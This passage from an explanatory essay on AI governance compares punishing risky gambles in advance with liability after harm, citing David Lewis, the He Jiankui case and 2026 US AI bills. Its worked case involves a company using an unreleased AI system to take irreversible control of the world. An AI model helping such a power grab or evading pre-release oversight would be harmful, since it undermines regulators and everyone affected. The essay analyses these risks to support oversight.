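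The philosopher David Lewis suggested one in "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989). In his example, everyone convicted of attempted murder draws lots for a severe or a light sentence, with odds that match the danger to the victim. Two people who fired the same shot would face the same lottery, so in one sense they would receive the same punishment, even if only one drew the severe sentence. Lewis thought that existing practice is in effect such a lottery, with the victim's survival or death as the draw, but he left open whether that makes it just.

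The company's gamble would be a lottery with a 20% chance of a severe sentence for its leaders. Lewis's defence works only if the losers serve their sentences, but these leaders never would, because the disaster that triggered the sentence would also remove anyone who could carry it out.

Judging people by results is also convenient, because prosecutors can prove a death more easily than a risk. To convict an executive of carelessness alone, they would have to establish how likely the executive thought harm was. Investigating every careless act would also intrude on everybody's life, whereas waiting for harm limits prosecutors to cases that plainly matter. Waiting is sensible for driving, since crashes are common and survivors can give evidence, but it is a poor policy for a danger that might leave no survivors.

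Some laws already punish people for endangering others. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, makes it an offence to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is harmed. Such a law treats the lucky and unlucky companies alike and lets the police act before the result is known. But almost everyone endangers other people to some degree, and executives are entitled to know in advance how much risk is criminal. A legislature could mostly avoid this problem by banning companies from taking a particular step without permission. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the company did so, not how dangerous the step was.

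### The He Jiankui affair

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV commonly needs to enter human cells. A third child was born the following year. The children may pass the changes on to their own children, and nobody knows how to undo them. The fathers in He's study had HIV, but fertility clinics could already keep a father's infection from reaching the child, so the editing carried a large risk for a small benefit.

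In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. The court found that the three were not qualified to practise as doctors, had broken state rules on research and treatment, and had forged ethical review documents. It did not need proof that the editing had harmed the girls, and it did not wait to see how healthy they would be as adults.

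The Chinese law on illegal medical practice does set heavier punishments for worse results. The maximum was three years when no patient had suffered serious harm. Serious damage to a patient's health would have raised the range to three to ten years, and a death would have raised the minimum to ten. He was therefore punished for the gamble alone, at a level the law had set in advance.

If the twins live to 90 in perfect health, everyone should be pleased. But their health would do little to vindicate the experiment, since most people never catch HIV, and it would not give He the permission he lacked. People can condemn He without thinking less of the children, who have the same rights as anyone else and perhaps a special claim to medical care.

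People could treat the lucky company's leaders similarly, by keeping what works in the arrangement, removing the leaders from any position they can still be removed from, and punishing them for acting without permission. If the threat of prison would make the leaders cling to control, that is a practical argument for leniency. It might then be worth offering them immunity in return for giving up power, but only to get them to leave, not to reward their success.

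He was much easier to punish than the company would be, because the state that tried him was far stronger than he was. A successful company might be stronger than any court, so stopping it beforehand matters more.

### Approval or liability in the 2026 bills

In late 2026 the US Congress was considering bills that would use both approval beforehand and liability afterwards, though none had become law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as creating a licensing system in which companies need approval before they release an advanced model. The licensing authority would have to judge the gamble on the evidence available at the time. A company that released a model without approval would have broken the law even if the model turned out to be harmless.

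The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A claim would arise only after a model had acted against someone. But Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone inside or outside the company uses them, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

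The two tools would treat a company that gambled without permission very differently:

| What happens | Required approval | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator learns of the plan | It can refuse permission | No claim yet |
| The gamble succeeds and hurts nobody | The company has broken the law | No claim |
| A smaller accident injures people | The company has broken the law | Victims can sue |
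| Everyone dies | Nobody can enforce the law | Nobody can sue |

Weil prefers liability as the main tool because it doesn't require officials to know how to make an AI system safe. Companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and a jury after an accident has evidence that nobody had before it. For similar reasons, a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) makes developers strictly liable, so that they have a strong incentive to make their models safe before release. But Weil accepts that governments may need approval rules as a backstop if warning shots are unlikely. The worked case is a clear example of this risk, because the company takes a single irreversible step and there may be no smaller accidents before it.

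Government approval already has a precedent. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, then received approval for a broad release, which Axios reported on 8 July 2026.

Rules about releasing models might still not cover the company in the worked case, which could impose its arrangement using a system it had never released. The SAFE AI draft's testing of internal systems would be more useful here. American approval would not be a mandate, since a US regulator can permit a company to act but cannot consent on behalf of the rest of the world.

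In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) says the act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A fine would hardly deter a company that expected to control the future, but an order to stop could prevent the gamble if officials learned of it in time. Hashim and colleagues say the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the act's other measures would take 18 months.
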